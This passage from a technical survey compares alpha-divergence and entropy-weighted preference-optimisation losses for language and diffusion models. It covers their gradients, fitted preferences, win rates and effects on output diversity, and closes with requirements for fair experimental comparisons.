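For a pair at the start of training, with q = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the chosen response has a density ratio of 0.5/0.999, or about 0.5, and the rejected response has a ratio of 0.5/0.001 = 500. The table gives each response's contribution to the loss.

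| Alpha | Chosen response | Rejected response | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

The rejected response accounts for most of the loss, especially near reverse KL.

Training depends on the slope of the loss rather than its size. Gradient descent raises the gap g in proportion to

( q(1 − q)/α ) × [ ((1 − ε)/q)^α − (ε/(1 − q))^α ].

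At alpha = 1, this is 1 − ε − q. The next table compares a pair that the policy strongly misranks, a pair that it doesn't clearly rank either way, and a pair that it already ranks correctly.

| Gap g (share q) | EXO | Alpha = 0.1 | Alpha = 0.5 | Alpha = 0.9 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (1.8%) | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 0 (50%) | 1.73 | 1.34 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 4 (98.2%) | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

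DPO gives the most weight to the pair that the policy ranks worst. At alpha = 0.1, f-PO gives that pair less than a seventh of the weight it gives the pair on which the policy is undecided. A low alpha therefore concentrates training on undecided pairs and gives much less weight to pairs where the policy strongly disagrees with the label. Rafailov and colleagues had found that removing DPO's extra weight on misranked pairs could make the model degenerate, yet f-PO works well at this setting.

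### The alpha sweep on Pythia

Han and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the helpfulness part of Anthropic HH at several values of alpha and measured win rates. The win rate changed smoothly from EXO's level near alpha = 0 to DPO's level near alpha = 1, and was highest at alpha = 0.1. They also compared six divergences and found that the alpha-divergence generally performed best. Jeffrey's divergence, the sum of the two KLs, was competitive.

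They then used alpha = 0.1 on HH and on TL;DR, a Reddit summarisation task. GPT-4 compared each model's output with the reference model's output and with the response annotators preferred. Some runs used stored pairs for training, and others used four sampled responses scored by a reward model.

| Training | TL;DR, against reference (%) | TL;DR, against preferred (%) | HH, against reference (%) | HH, against preferred (%) |
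|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 57.0 | 30.5 | 58.0 | 37.0 |
| EXO, pairs | 83.0 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 51.0 |
| f-PO, pairs | 84.0 | 61.5 | 80.5 | 56.0 |
| DPO, reward model | 70.0 | 41.0 | 75.5 | 49.0 |
| EXO, reward model | 84.5 | 64.0 | 83.5 | 60.0 |
| f-PO, reward model | 87.5 | 60.0 | 85.0 | 63.5 |

On stored pairs, f-PO beats DPO by 19 to 31 points and EXO by 1 to 7.5. GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts per comparison, so each win rate has a standard error of up to about 5 points, and the lead over EXO could be noise. With a reward model, f-PO is on average one point ahead of EXO. It does about as well as sampling 128 responses from the reference model and keeping the one with the highest reward.

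f-PO's lead over DPO is too large to be noise, but it depends on a weak baseline, whose scores Han and colleagues copied from Ji and colleagues. In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia 2.8B on HH with their own settings. Their DPO model won 71.5% of comparisons with the reference model and 48.5% with the preferred responses. f-PO at alpha = 0.1 won 75.5% and 52.0%, a smaller lead of about 4 points.

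These experiments measure only win rates, so the alpha sweep does not trace a reward-diversity frontier.

### Llama-3 and Mistral results

For larger models, Han and colleagues replaced the gap g with SimPO's length-normalised version, including its margin. They tried several alphas for each model and reported the best. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

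| Model | Reported alpha | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO (%) | AlpacaEval 2: f-PO (%) | Arena-Hard: SimPO (%) | Arena-Hard: f-PO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.99 | 21.5 | 23.7 | 16.6 | 16.8 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 0.925 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 21.0 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.99 | 22.0 | 23.5 | 23.4 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 0.99 | 44.7 | 45.3 | 33.8 | 33.5 |

The best alphas are close to forward KL, at the opposite end from the Pythia result. The runs also differ in model, data and the form of the gap, so they do not show why the best alpha changed.

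An alpha of 0.99 barely changes the loss. With ε = 0.001, its pull differs from the pull at alpha = 1 by about 3% or less for gaps between −4 and 4. So small a change seems unlikely to raise the Llama-3 base model's Arena-Hard score by 4.8 points. Choosing the best of several runs, or small differences in other settings, may explain part of the gain.

The training data made a larger difference than f-PO. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score with the Llama-3 instruct model rose from 44.7% to 53.7% with a newer version of the preference data, while f-PO added 0.6 points on the older version.

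### Whether the pairwise loss keeps the intended optimum

Kim and colleagues object that minimizing f-PO's pairwise loss no longer recovers the target policy. Under DPO, if 73% of annotators prefer response A to response B, the best-fitting model also predicts a 73% probability that A is preferred. With other generator functions for the f-divergence, the predicted probability generally differs from the annotators' rate.

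Their example uses Jeffrey's divergence, but the proof has two weaknesses. It drops the rejected response's term from the loss. That term vanishes for DPO as ε shrinks, but it grows without limit under Jeffrey's divergence. The proof also treats q^(1−q) as the probability of a label, but the values for the two possible labels do not sum to one.

A direct calculation on the full loss supports their conclusion. Suppose that a share P of annotators prefer A, and average the loss over both labels. For an alpha-divergence, the best fit satisfies

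q/(1 − q) = [ ( P(1 − ε)^α + (1 − P)ε^α ) / ( (1 − P)(1 − ε)^α + P ε^α ) ]^(1/α).

For EXO, the fitted gap is (2P − 1) log( (1 − ε)/ε ). The next table applies these formulas to a true reward gap of 1, with ε = 0.001.

| Loss | Fitted preference for A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 73% | 1.0 |
| Alpha = 0.9 | 75% | 1.1 |
| Alpha = 0.5 | 87% | 1.9 |
| Alpha = 0.1 | 96% | 3.1 |
| EXO | 96% | 3.2 |

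Lower alphas exaggerate the preference because the labels are hard. Each annotation sets a target share of 99.9% for the chosen response, and losses near reverse KL put the fitted share close to the majority's target instead of averaging the labels. For this pair, f-PO at alpha = 0.1 moves the policy about as far as DPO would with beta a third as large. Without smoothing, the fitted gap would be the true gap divided by alpha, or 10 at alpha = 0.1.

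f-PO's theory partly answers this objection. Han and colleagues prove their guarantee for the version with known rewards, in the limit of many responses per prompt. With known rewards, even two responses are enough to keep the optimum, because the target share for each pair in this example is then 73% and the ideal policy matches every pair exactly under any generator. The objection therefore applies to training on stored labels, which is how most developers would use f-PO.

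Kim and colleagues propose Bregman preference optimization (BPO), a family of losses that weight pairs differently but have the same optimum as DPO. For each pair, BPO fits the ratio exp(−g) to the odds that an annotator would prefer the rejected response. Every loss in the family is minimized at the true gap when the policy can represent it.

### Diversity under f-PO

Kim and colleagues also measured diversity, which the f-PO experiments did not. They trained every model from the same reference with β = 0.1 and sampled five responses to each of 100 HH prompts. The second column adds the fitted preference from the calculation above, extended to Jensen-Shannon and Jeffrey's divergence.

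| Loss | A 73% preference becomes | Win rate against preferred (%) | Win rate against reference (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 73% | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.80 | 0.145 |
| f-PO, Jensen-Shannon | 86% | 54.5 | 76.0 | 2.53 | 0.154 |
| f-PO, Jeffrey | 87% | 51.5 | 68.0 | 2.44 | 0.166 |
| f-PO, alpha = 0.1 | 96% | 52.0 | 75.5 | 2.30 | 0.168 |
| EXO | 96% | 49.5 | 70.5 | 2.32 | 0.182 |

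Every alternative to DPO produced less varied text, and entropy fell almost exactly in line with how much each loss exaggerates a preference. This suggests the losses reduce diversity partly by moving the policy further from the reference model, as a lower beta would. Kim and colleagues did not vary beta in this comparison, so DPO with a lower beta might give similar results.

Jensen-Shannon beat alpha = 0.1 on both win rates and both diversity measures, although the win rates differ by less than their likely error. The effect of alpha = 0.1 also depended strongly on where the divergence was used. As a penalty in f-DPO, it raised entropy from DPO's 2.80 to 3.13 and lowered the win rate against the reference to 64.0%, but as a matching loss it lowered entropy to 2.30.

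The pattern did not repeat on TL;DR, where Kim and colleagues trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J with β = 0.5. f-PO with Jensen-Shannon had a higher win rate than DPO against the preferred summaries (52.5% vs. 47.0%) and slightly higher entropy (0.302 vs. 0.276). Exaggerated preferences therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

The best BPO loss reached win rates of 57.0% and 77.0% on HH with an entropy of 3.01, beating DPO on every measure. Kim and colleagues clipped its ratio exp(−g) at 0.01 for stability. Ordinary clipping makes the gradient zero once a pair's gap g exceeds 4.6, while DPO's gradient shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. Some of the extra diversity may come from this cutoff.

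### Mislabelled pairs in image models

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. Diffusion-DPO adapts DPO to these models and learns from pairs of images made for the same prompt. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *α-DPO* that such objectives minimise forward KL, and argue that its mass-covering behaviour makes them sensitive to noisy labels. Their loss uses an alpha-divergence, with alpha adapted to the data, to move toward mode-seeking behaviour and limit the influence of outliers. They report better robustness and preference alignment than existing methods on synthetic and real datasets.

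In the f-PO form of the loss, a lower alpha can reduce the effect of a mislabelled pair. Suppose the policy has learned from many other pairs to prefer image A to image B with a gap of 4, but one mislabelled pair favours B. DPO pulls on this pair with a strength of 0.98, while f-PO at alpha = 0.1 pulls with a strength of only 0.18. The weaker pull also slows the correction when a pair is labelled correctly and the policy has misjudged it.

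Exaggerating the majority's preference is also useful when the minority labels are mistakes. If everyone prefers A but 20% of the labels are flipped, DPO fits an 80% preference for A, while f-PO fits 93% at alpha = 0.5 and 98% at alpha = 0.1. But the labels look the same if 20% of people actually prefer B. Li and colleagues count both labelling errors and individual preferences as sources of noise, so a loss that is robust to noise in their sense could suppress minority tastes.

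The name *α-DPO* also refers to a 2024 language-model method that adapts the reward margin for each pair. Its alpha does not select an alpha-divergence. Sun, Xia and colleagues also train image models in *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, but they change the penalty toward the reference, as f-DPO does.

### Reverse KL for image models

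*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses reverse KL itself. Its method, DMPO, applies the EXO loss to image pairs. The gap g now compares whole sequences of denoising steps, and averaging over these takes too much computation. DMPO therefore computes the loss at one random step and uses Jensen's inequality to show that this gives an upper bound on the intended loss.

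Jensen's inequality requires a convex loss, and the EXO loss is convex only over part of its range. Li and colleagues prove that this part includes both the starting gap of 0 and the target gap. At the smoothing value they use most, ε = 0.01 (they call it alpha), the convex part begins at a gap of about −0.4. The bound can fail for pairs with a gap below that, which the model misranks by a wider margin.

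The smoothing value ε also determines how much DMPO exaggerates preferences. With ε = 0.01, the best fit to a 73% preference is 89%. With ε = 0.1, which DMPO uses for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the best fit is 73%, so reverse KL almost recovers the true preference in this case.

In a toy test, Li and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on points in a plane, with preferred points drawn from two clusters in a ratio of 6 to 4. Diffusion-DPO spread its samples across the region, while DMPO concentrated on the larger cluster, as intended. If the clusters stood for two kinds of image that people like, DMPO would mostly drop the less common kind.

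The main experiments used 851,293 image pairs from Pick-a-Pic V2, a collection of user preferences. The table shows how often DMPO's image beat Diffusion-DPO's according to PickScore, a model that predicts which image people will prefer.

| Base model | Pick-a-Pic prompts | HPS prompts | PartiPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 73.4% | 74.0% | 69.3% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 51.5% | 51.3% | 56.1% |

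The advantage is large with the older model and small with the newer one. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, supervised fine-tuning alone had a higher average PickScore than Diffusion-DPO on all three prompt sets. When scored with HPS, a different preference model, DMPO roughly tied with supervised fine-tuning, winning 48% to 51% of comparisons. But human raters preferred DMPO to every baseline in a study with 100 prompts.

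Li and colleagues also say that DMPO enhances diversity, but their five automated measures score each image separately for appeal and agreement with the prompt. None of them measures variety among images for the same prompt, and the toy test suggests that DMPO produces less of it.

### Ranked lists

Annotators or reward models can rank several responses at once instead of choosing between two. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) introduces f-RPO to learn from these ranked lists. f-RPO uses f-divergences to compare the distribution of higher-ranked responses with that of lower-ranked ones, whereas f-PO uses them to compare the policy with a target. Training f-RPO estimates how far apart the two response distributions are.

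Each response has the implied reward r = β log(π/π₀). The loss decreases with r for the better response in a pair and increases with r for the worse one. Among the better responses, higher-ranked ones count more, and pairs with larger differences in rank receive more weight. Under total variation, for example, the better response contributes −σ(r)/2 to the loss and the worse one contributes +σ(r)/2.

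If R is the ratio of a response's probability among higher-ranked responses to its probability among lower-ranked ones, the ideal policy under reverse KL is proportional to

π₀(y) R(y)^(1/β).

"Reverse KL" here means the KL from the lower-ranked distribution to the higher-ranked one, so it does not make the policy mode-seeking in the earlier sense. By the paper's formulas, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon give the same ideal policy. Squared Hellinger halves the exponent, which has the same effect as doubling beta.

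Haldar and colleagues compared six divergences on Qwen2.5-0.5B, using 1,675 training prompts with five ranked responses each. They used Spearman correlation to measure how well the policy's average log-probabilities per token reproduced the true ranking of held-out responses. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none.

| Training | Spearman correlation | Best response ranked first (%) |
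|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.031 | 23.9 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 | 28.9 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 28.1 |
| f-RPO, Pearson chi-squared | 0.105 | 27.7 |
| f-RPO, Jensen-Shannon | 0.104 | 28.0 |
| f-RPO, squared Hellinger | 0.094 | 27.8 |
| f-RPO, forward KL | 0.093 | 26.9 |

Whether f-RPO improves on older methods depends on the choice of divergence. Ordinary DPO reached a correlation of 0.100, and its extension to ranked lists reached 0.113. Only the reverse KL and total variation versions of f-RPO exceeded 0.113. Since reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon have the same ideal policy, the differences among them must come from limited data, limited capacity or the path of training.

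A higher ranking correlation did not always lead to better answers. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, reverse KL had a higher ranking correlation than total variation (0.154 against 0.129), but its answers beat the base model's 70% of the time, compared with 81% for total variation. Total variation also produced better answers than reverse KL with two of the other three models tested. Haldar and colleagues generated one answer per prompt by always choosing the most likely token, so they could not measure diversity.

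## Choosing the parameter and its rivals

Developers can use a sweep to choose a fixed alpha, change alpha on a schedule during training, or adjust it in response to a training signal. They can also keep the same divergence and change the sampling temperature, the entropy weight or beta. All of these trade reward against diversity, and changing the sampling temperature doesn't require retraining.

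A sweep is the simplest way to set alpha, but the best value often does not transfer. f-PO worked best at 0.1 on Pythia and at 0.925 to 0.99 on Mistral and Llama-3, while alpha-DPG reached its best coverage at 0.75 and its best precision at 0.003. Testing each value requires a full training run, and a new model or task may need another sweep.

### APO's guarded schedule

Wang designed APO to set alpha automatically. For each prompt, APO samples eight answers and compares two distributions over them. The target distribution gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(A), where A is the answer's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The policy's distribution reflects how much training has changed each answer's probability since the policy generated it.

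Wang argues that training should begin near forward KL, while the policy is still finding good answers, and move toward reverse KL once it has found them. A fixed timetable could make this move while the policy is confident but wrong. APO's main rule therefore lowers alpha only when the policy is both confident and improving:

α = 0.9 − 0.55 c v,

c = 1 − H / log 8,

v = max( 0, tanh( (R − b)/s ) ).

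Here H is the entropy of the policy's distribution over the eight answers, R is the mean reward, b is a running average of past rewards, and s is a reward scale that starts at 0.5.

Suppose H is 1.04, half its maximum, so c = 0.5. If the mean reward is 0.6 and the running average is 0.5, then v = tanh(0.2) = 0.197 and the formula gives α = 0.846. APO then smooths the change by giving the previous value 90% of the weight, so α moves only from 0.9 to 0.895. If the reward had stalled, v would be 0 and the formula would give 0.9, however confident the policy was.

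As printed, however, the algorithm never lowers alpha. It measures each answer's change in probability relative to the policy that generated the answers before making the update. The two policies are still identical at that point, so every answer has a probability of 1/8 and c is always 0. The rule could take effect only if training made several updates on the same answers.

### Holding the effective sample size at half the group

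APO's alternative rule limits how far a few answers can dominate an update. It weights each answer by (target/policy)^α and rescales the weights to sum to one. The effective sample size is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. With eight answers, it ranges from 1, when a single answer has all the weight, to 8, when all the weights are equal. The rule sets α so that the effective sample size is 4.

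Suppose that one of eight answers is correct, that the correct answer has a reward of 1 and the others 0, and that the policy is uniform over them. The target then makes the correct answer about 20.6 times as likely as each incorrect one. At alpha = 1, the effective sample size is only 1.8. At alpha = 0.58, the correct answer has 5.9 times the weight of each incorrect one, and the effective sample size is 4.

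With two correct answers, the same calculation gives an alpha of 0.81. With three or more, the effective sample size stays above 4 even at alpha = 1. This rule therefore moves alpha toward forward KL as the policy gets more answers right, which is the opposite of what the guarded schedule does.

### Why APO's variants performed alike

Wang tested both rules and a fixed alpha of 0.6 by training Qwen3-1.7B on medium-difficulty mathematics problems. The baselines were GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses whole-response probabilities, and ADPO, which corresponds to alpha = 1. All five runs ended with a mean reward of about 0.6 to 0.7, and Wang concludes that the choice of divergence had limited impact on this task.

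The formulas suggest why. Rewards were either 0 or 1, so within each group all correct answers have the same target probability, and so do all incorrect ones. If the policy's distribution is uniform, every alpha raises the correct answers equally and lowers the incorrect ones equally. Alpha then affects only how large the update is on each prompt, and so how much training emphasizes hard prompts. At alpha = 0.9, the gap between correct and incorrect weights is 4.5 times as large for a prompt with one correct answer as for a prompt with seven. At alpha = 0.35, it is 1.8 times as large.

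Wang also warns that values below about 0.3 consistently collapsed entropy without clear gains in reward, probably because the target already concentrates on a few correct answers. Wang recommends a minimum of 0.3 to 0.4 for tasks like this one. That minimum need not apply to other targets. For example, alpha-DPG trained at 0.001 reached high precision, though it lost coverage. The APO comparison reports only reward, so we can't tell from it whether either rule preserved more diversity than a fixed alpha.

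### Adapting alpha to each preference pair

The image-training method *α-DPO* gives every preference pair its own alpha:

α = μ q,

where q is the policy's share for the preferred image, as in f-PO, and μ sets the scale. A pair that the model ranks in agreement with its label gets a high alpha. A pair that the model ranks the other way, which may be mislabelled, gets a low one.

With μ = 1, for example, a pair with an implied reward gap of 4 has an alpha of 0.98, while a pair with a gap of −4 has an alpha of 0.018. The smaller alpha weakens the second pair's influence on training about as much as the fixed alpha of 0.1 did in the earlier example. Every pair starts with q = 0.5, so alpha starts at μ/2 and rises as the model learns to rank the pairs. Like APO's sample-size rule, this rule tends to move toward forward KL during training.

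On Stable Diffusion XL, the adaptive version scored 1.054 on ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences between images. The best fixed alpha scored 1.019 and ordinary Diffusion-DPO scored 0.973, so a fixed alpha provided more than half of the gain over Diffusion-DPO. With 20% of the labels flipped, the adaptive version scored 1.001 and Diffusion-DPO scored 0.910. These scores measure the quality of single images, not the variety among them.

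### The curriculum test

Kruszewski and colleagues suggested an experiment to separate the effect of the training path from that of the model's limited capacity. Training would start near forward KL and gradually move toward reverse KL. If the final model kept more diversity than one trained near reverse KL throughout, the path would matter. If the two models ended up equally diverse, capacity would be the main explanation.

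Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, come closest to running this test. Their loss depends on Δ, the log of the policy's probability minus the log of the target's:

L(Δ) = ( e^(−αΔ) − 1 )/α² + Δ/α.

As alpha approaches 0, the loss L becomes the squared error Δ²/2. On the policy's own samples, the average gradient of L equals the gradient of the alpha-divergence. On samples from another source, L still reaches its minimum where the policy matches the target, as long as that source can produce everything the target can.

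Fawkes and Hartford used this loss to train a model that builds molecules step by step. A fixed alpha of 0.25 (0.75 in the paper) gave more diverse molecules than reverse KL, while a fixed alpha of −0.2 (1.2 in the paper) led to collapse. Moving alpha from 0.25 to −0.2 during training gave diverse molecules with high rewards. This run and the collapsed one both ended at −0.2, so the difference must come from the path alpha took. The path also mattered in Dymetman's small model, where starting from a solution for a larger beta reduced collapse.

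The scheduled run spent less time near its final alpha, so longer training there might have collapsed its diversity too. A stricter test would hold the final alpha until diversity stopped changing. Fawkes and Hartford also found that a schedule gave the best trade-off for a model generating images of odd or even digits. They kept each divergence fixed in their language-model runs, so the curriculum still needs a test on reasoning.

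### A separate weight on entropy

Reverse KL is the difference between two quantities:

KL(π || π₀) = H(π, π₀) − H(π).

H(π) is the policy's entropy. H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π₀ over the policy's samples, which is high when the policy produces responses that are rare under the reference. The usual penalty weights the two equally. Two groups independently proposed weighting them separately. With T as the relative weight on entropy, the objective is

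maximise E[ r(x, y) ] + Tβ H(π) − β H(π, π₀),

and the ideal policy is proportional to

π₀(y)^(1/T) exp( r(y)/(Tβ) ).

This is the ordinary RLHF target raised to the power 1/T, so T acts as a temperature on whole responses. DPO needs only one change, to the coefficient on the policy's log-probabilities:

loss = −log σ( Tβ log[ π(chosen)/π(rejected) ] − β log[ π₀(chosen)/π₀(rejected) ] ).

*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2025) calls its method H-DPO and writes T as alpha. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) calls its method Soft Preference Learning and writes T as alpha/beta. Alpha does not select a divergence in either paper. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same weighting to multi-turn coding agents.

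Setting T above 1 is equivalent to adding the entropy bonus described earlier, with η = (T − 1)β. It therefore evens out the probabilities of equally rewarded answers, which changing alpha or beta in a penalty cannot do.

Raising T also cannot lower the ideal policy's entropy at a given expected reward, because that policy maximises T H(π) − H(π, π₀) among all policies with that reward. Changing alpha carries no such guarantee, as the earlier three-response example showed. In that example, setting T = 2 under reverse KL raises the entropy from 1.061 to 1.064 at the same expected reward, and no policy with that reward can exceed 1.065.

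*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) derives the same form of ideal policy by maximising entropy while requiring at least as much reward as the RLHF policy and no larger a KL to the reference. But the ideal RLHF policy already has the smallest KL of any policy with that reward, so it is the only policy that satisfies both constraints. A policy can therefore gain entropy only by giving up some reward or moving further from the reference.

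### H-DPO: less entropy in training, more in sampling

Omura and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with the recipe for Zephyr, an open chat model, using three seeds for each setting. The benchmarks cover school mathematics (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and following instructions (IFEval).

| T | Beta | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | IFEval (%) | Entropy |
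|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 0.01 | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 | 1.32 |
| 1 (DPO) | 0.009 | 25.1 | 26.4 | 31.9 | 59.5 | not reported |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 | 0.98 |

Setting T slightly below 1 raised all four scores, although the GSM8K gains were about the size of the standard errors. Sharper sampling alone cannot explain the gains, because Omura and colleagues measured these scores at temperatures of 0 or 0.1, where every model samples almost deterministically.

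Lowering T reduced entropy at a sampling temperature of 1, and raising T to 1.2 increased entropy to 1.72. But training with a low T and then sampling at a higher temperature gave more entropy than DPO at the same accuracy on MMLU-Pro. On GSM8K, DPO had its best pass@k at a sampling temperature of 0.5 for most values of k, while the T = 0.8 model did best at 1 when k was large. On HumanEval, the T = 1.1 model did best with more than 100 samples.

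The results were less consistent with Llama-3.2-1B, whose HumanEval score fell from 2.7% to 0.6% at T = 0.9.

Omura and colleagues conclude that tuning beta cannot reproduce H-DPO's gains, but they tried only one other value, which was 10% lower. Slocum and colleagues used the same Zephyr recipe and found that raising beta from 0.01 to 0.1 substantially improved problem solving. A wider sweep of beta might therefore have matched some of H-DPO's gains.

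### Soft Preference Learning: more entropy in training

Slocum and colleagues wanted models to reflect the range of views in a population. Suppose that 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% another, and that the reference model gives both answers equal probability. With beta = 0.1, the ideal policy under reverse KL produces the majority's answer about a million times as often as the minority's. At T = 2 the ratio is still 1,024 to 1, and it matches the population's ratio of 4 to 1 only at T = 10. Slocum and colleagues found that settings between DPO and this proportional policy worked best in practice, partly because some disagreement in preference data is noise.

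They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic HH with T between 1 and 11 and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They compared these models with DPO at sampling temperatures up to 1.5, pairing each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. Soft Preference Learning had the better trade-off on all nine pairs. On six of them, it also beat DPO when DPO used three other sampling methods that exclude unlikely tokens.

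Slocum and colleagues attribute this to the difference between adjusting whole responses and adjusting one token at a time. Suppose response X has a probability of 0.40, set entirely by its first token, and response Y has a probability of 0.42, the product of 0.6 for its first token and 0.7 for its second. A token-level temperature of 2 changes X to 0.45 and Y to 0.33, making X the more likely response. Applying the same temperature to whole responses always preserves their order.

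This does not explain why the models stayed readable at high T. Nonsensical responses vastly outnumber sensible ones, so an ideal policy with T = 11 would produce mostly nonsense. The trained models did not, which suggests that training stopped well short of that policy.

Slocum and colleagues then tested the methods on mathematics, using the Zephyr recipe and 128 attempts per problem. The table shows the share of problems with at least one correct attempt.

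| Model | GSM8K, hard (%) | GSM8K, medium (%) | MATH, hard (%) | MATH, medium (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.8 | 85.3 | 28.0 | 69.1 |
| DPO, temperature 1.1 | 54.1 | 80.2 | 30.6 | 62.7 |
| DPO, temperature 1.2 | 21.7 | 63.9 | 21.3 | 46.9 |
| T = 1.1 | 58.3 | 81.1 | 29.2 | 62.0 |
| T = 1.2 | 43.1 | 74.4 | 31.9 | 67.0 |

More diversity helped on hard problems and hurt on medium ones. On hard problems, the best T beat the best temperature by 4 points on GSM8K and 1 point on MATH, but this advantage depended on the sampling method. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p sampling, which drops tokens much less likely than the top one, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on hard MATH problems.

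### Direct comparisons with a change of divergence

Slocum and colleagues also trained f-DPO at seven alphas from 0 to 1 as a baseline for their chat experiment, which lets them compare an entropy weight with a change of divergence. But they fixed beta at 0.1 throughout, so a difference between the methods could reflect how strongly each one held the policy near the reference.

Fawkes and Hartford compared fixed divergences on language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, training each configuration with three seeds. They again found the expected trade-off, with forward KL giving higher entropy but lower reward.

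*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) separates the effect of KL direction from that of the sample source, which the earlier penalty comparisons had mixed together. It distilled Qwen3 teachers of several sizes into a 0.6-billion-parameter student. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it for every teacher, whether or not the student generated the training samples, and teacher size had little effect. Each curve comes from one seed, and higher entropy alone does not show a better trade-off between diversity and quality.

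### What a fair test requires

To show that alpha improves the trade-off, a test needs several betas for each alpha. It should compare models at equal reward on held-out prompts, or at equal distance from the reference. Distance should be measured the same way for every model, because each penalty's ideal policy looks best under its own divergence.

The reverse KL model also needs to be sampled at a range of temperatures, with quality and diversity measured at each. If sampling it at a temperature of 1.1 gives the same quality and diversity as training with a new alpha, the extra training was unnecessary. Each setting also needs several training runs, because resampling answers from one model doesn't measure the variation between runs. Five alphas, four betas and three seeds would take 60 training runs, while the temperature sweep adds only sampling.

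The measure of diversity must suit the use. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, embedding distance, which compares numerical summaries of texts, kept rising with temperature even as the text became nonsense, while a language model judging the variety of content sometimes rated such text as less diverse. When a verifier can pick out correct answers, pass@k is more relevant, but it can rise without more varied answers to any one problem. With 128 attempts, raising the success rate on a hard problem from 0.2% to 0.4% increases the chance of solving it from 23% to 40%. Lowering the rate on an easier problem from 10% to 5% barely changes the chance of solving it, so shifting effort toward hard problems raises average pass@k.

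The next table compares five studies on these requirements. H-DPO varies the entropy weight, not alpha.

| Study | Several betas | Comparison at equal quality or distance | Temperature sweep of reverse KL | Repeated training seeds | Diversity measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-DPO, Wang and colleagues | No | No | Diversity only | None reported | Entropy and text overlap |
| alpha-DPG, Kruszewski and colleagues | Two, for GRPO only | Frontier of pass@1 and pass@256 | No | None reported | Pass@256 and proof variety |
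| APO, Wang | No | No | No | None reported | None |
| H-DPO, Omura and colleagues | Two, for DPO only | Yes, on MMLU-Pro | Yes | Three | Entropy, text overlap and pass@k |
| Soft Preference Learning, Slocum and colleagues | No | Quality-diversity curves | Yes | None reported | Meaning, content and solved problems |

H-DPO comes closest, but it does not change the divergence. Kruszewski and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 1, so GRPO at a higher temperature might have recovered some of the coverage they credit to alpha. Fawkes and Hartford varied the reward strength for each alpha, which is equivalent to trying several betas, but they describe this sweep for molecules, not language models.
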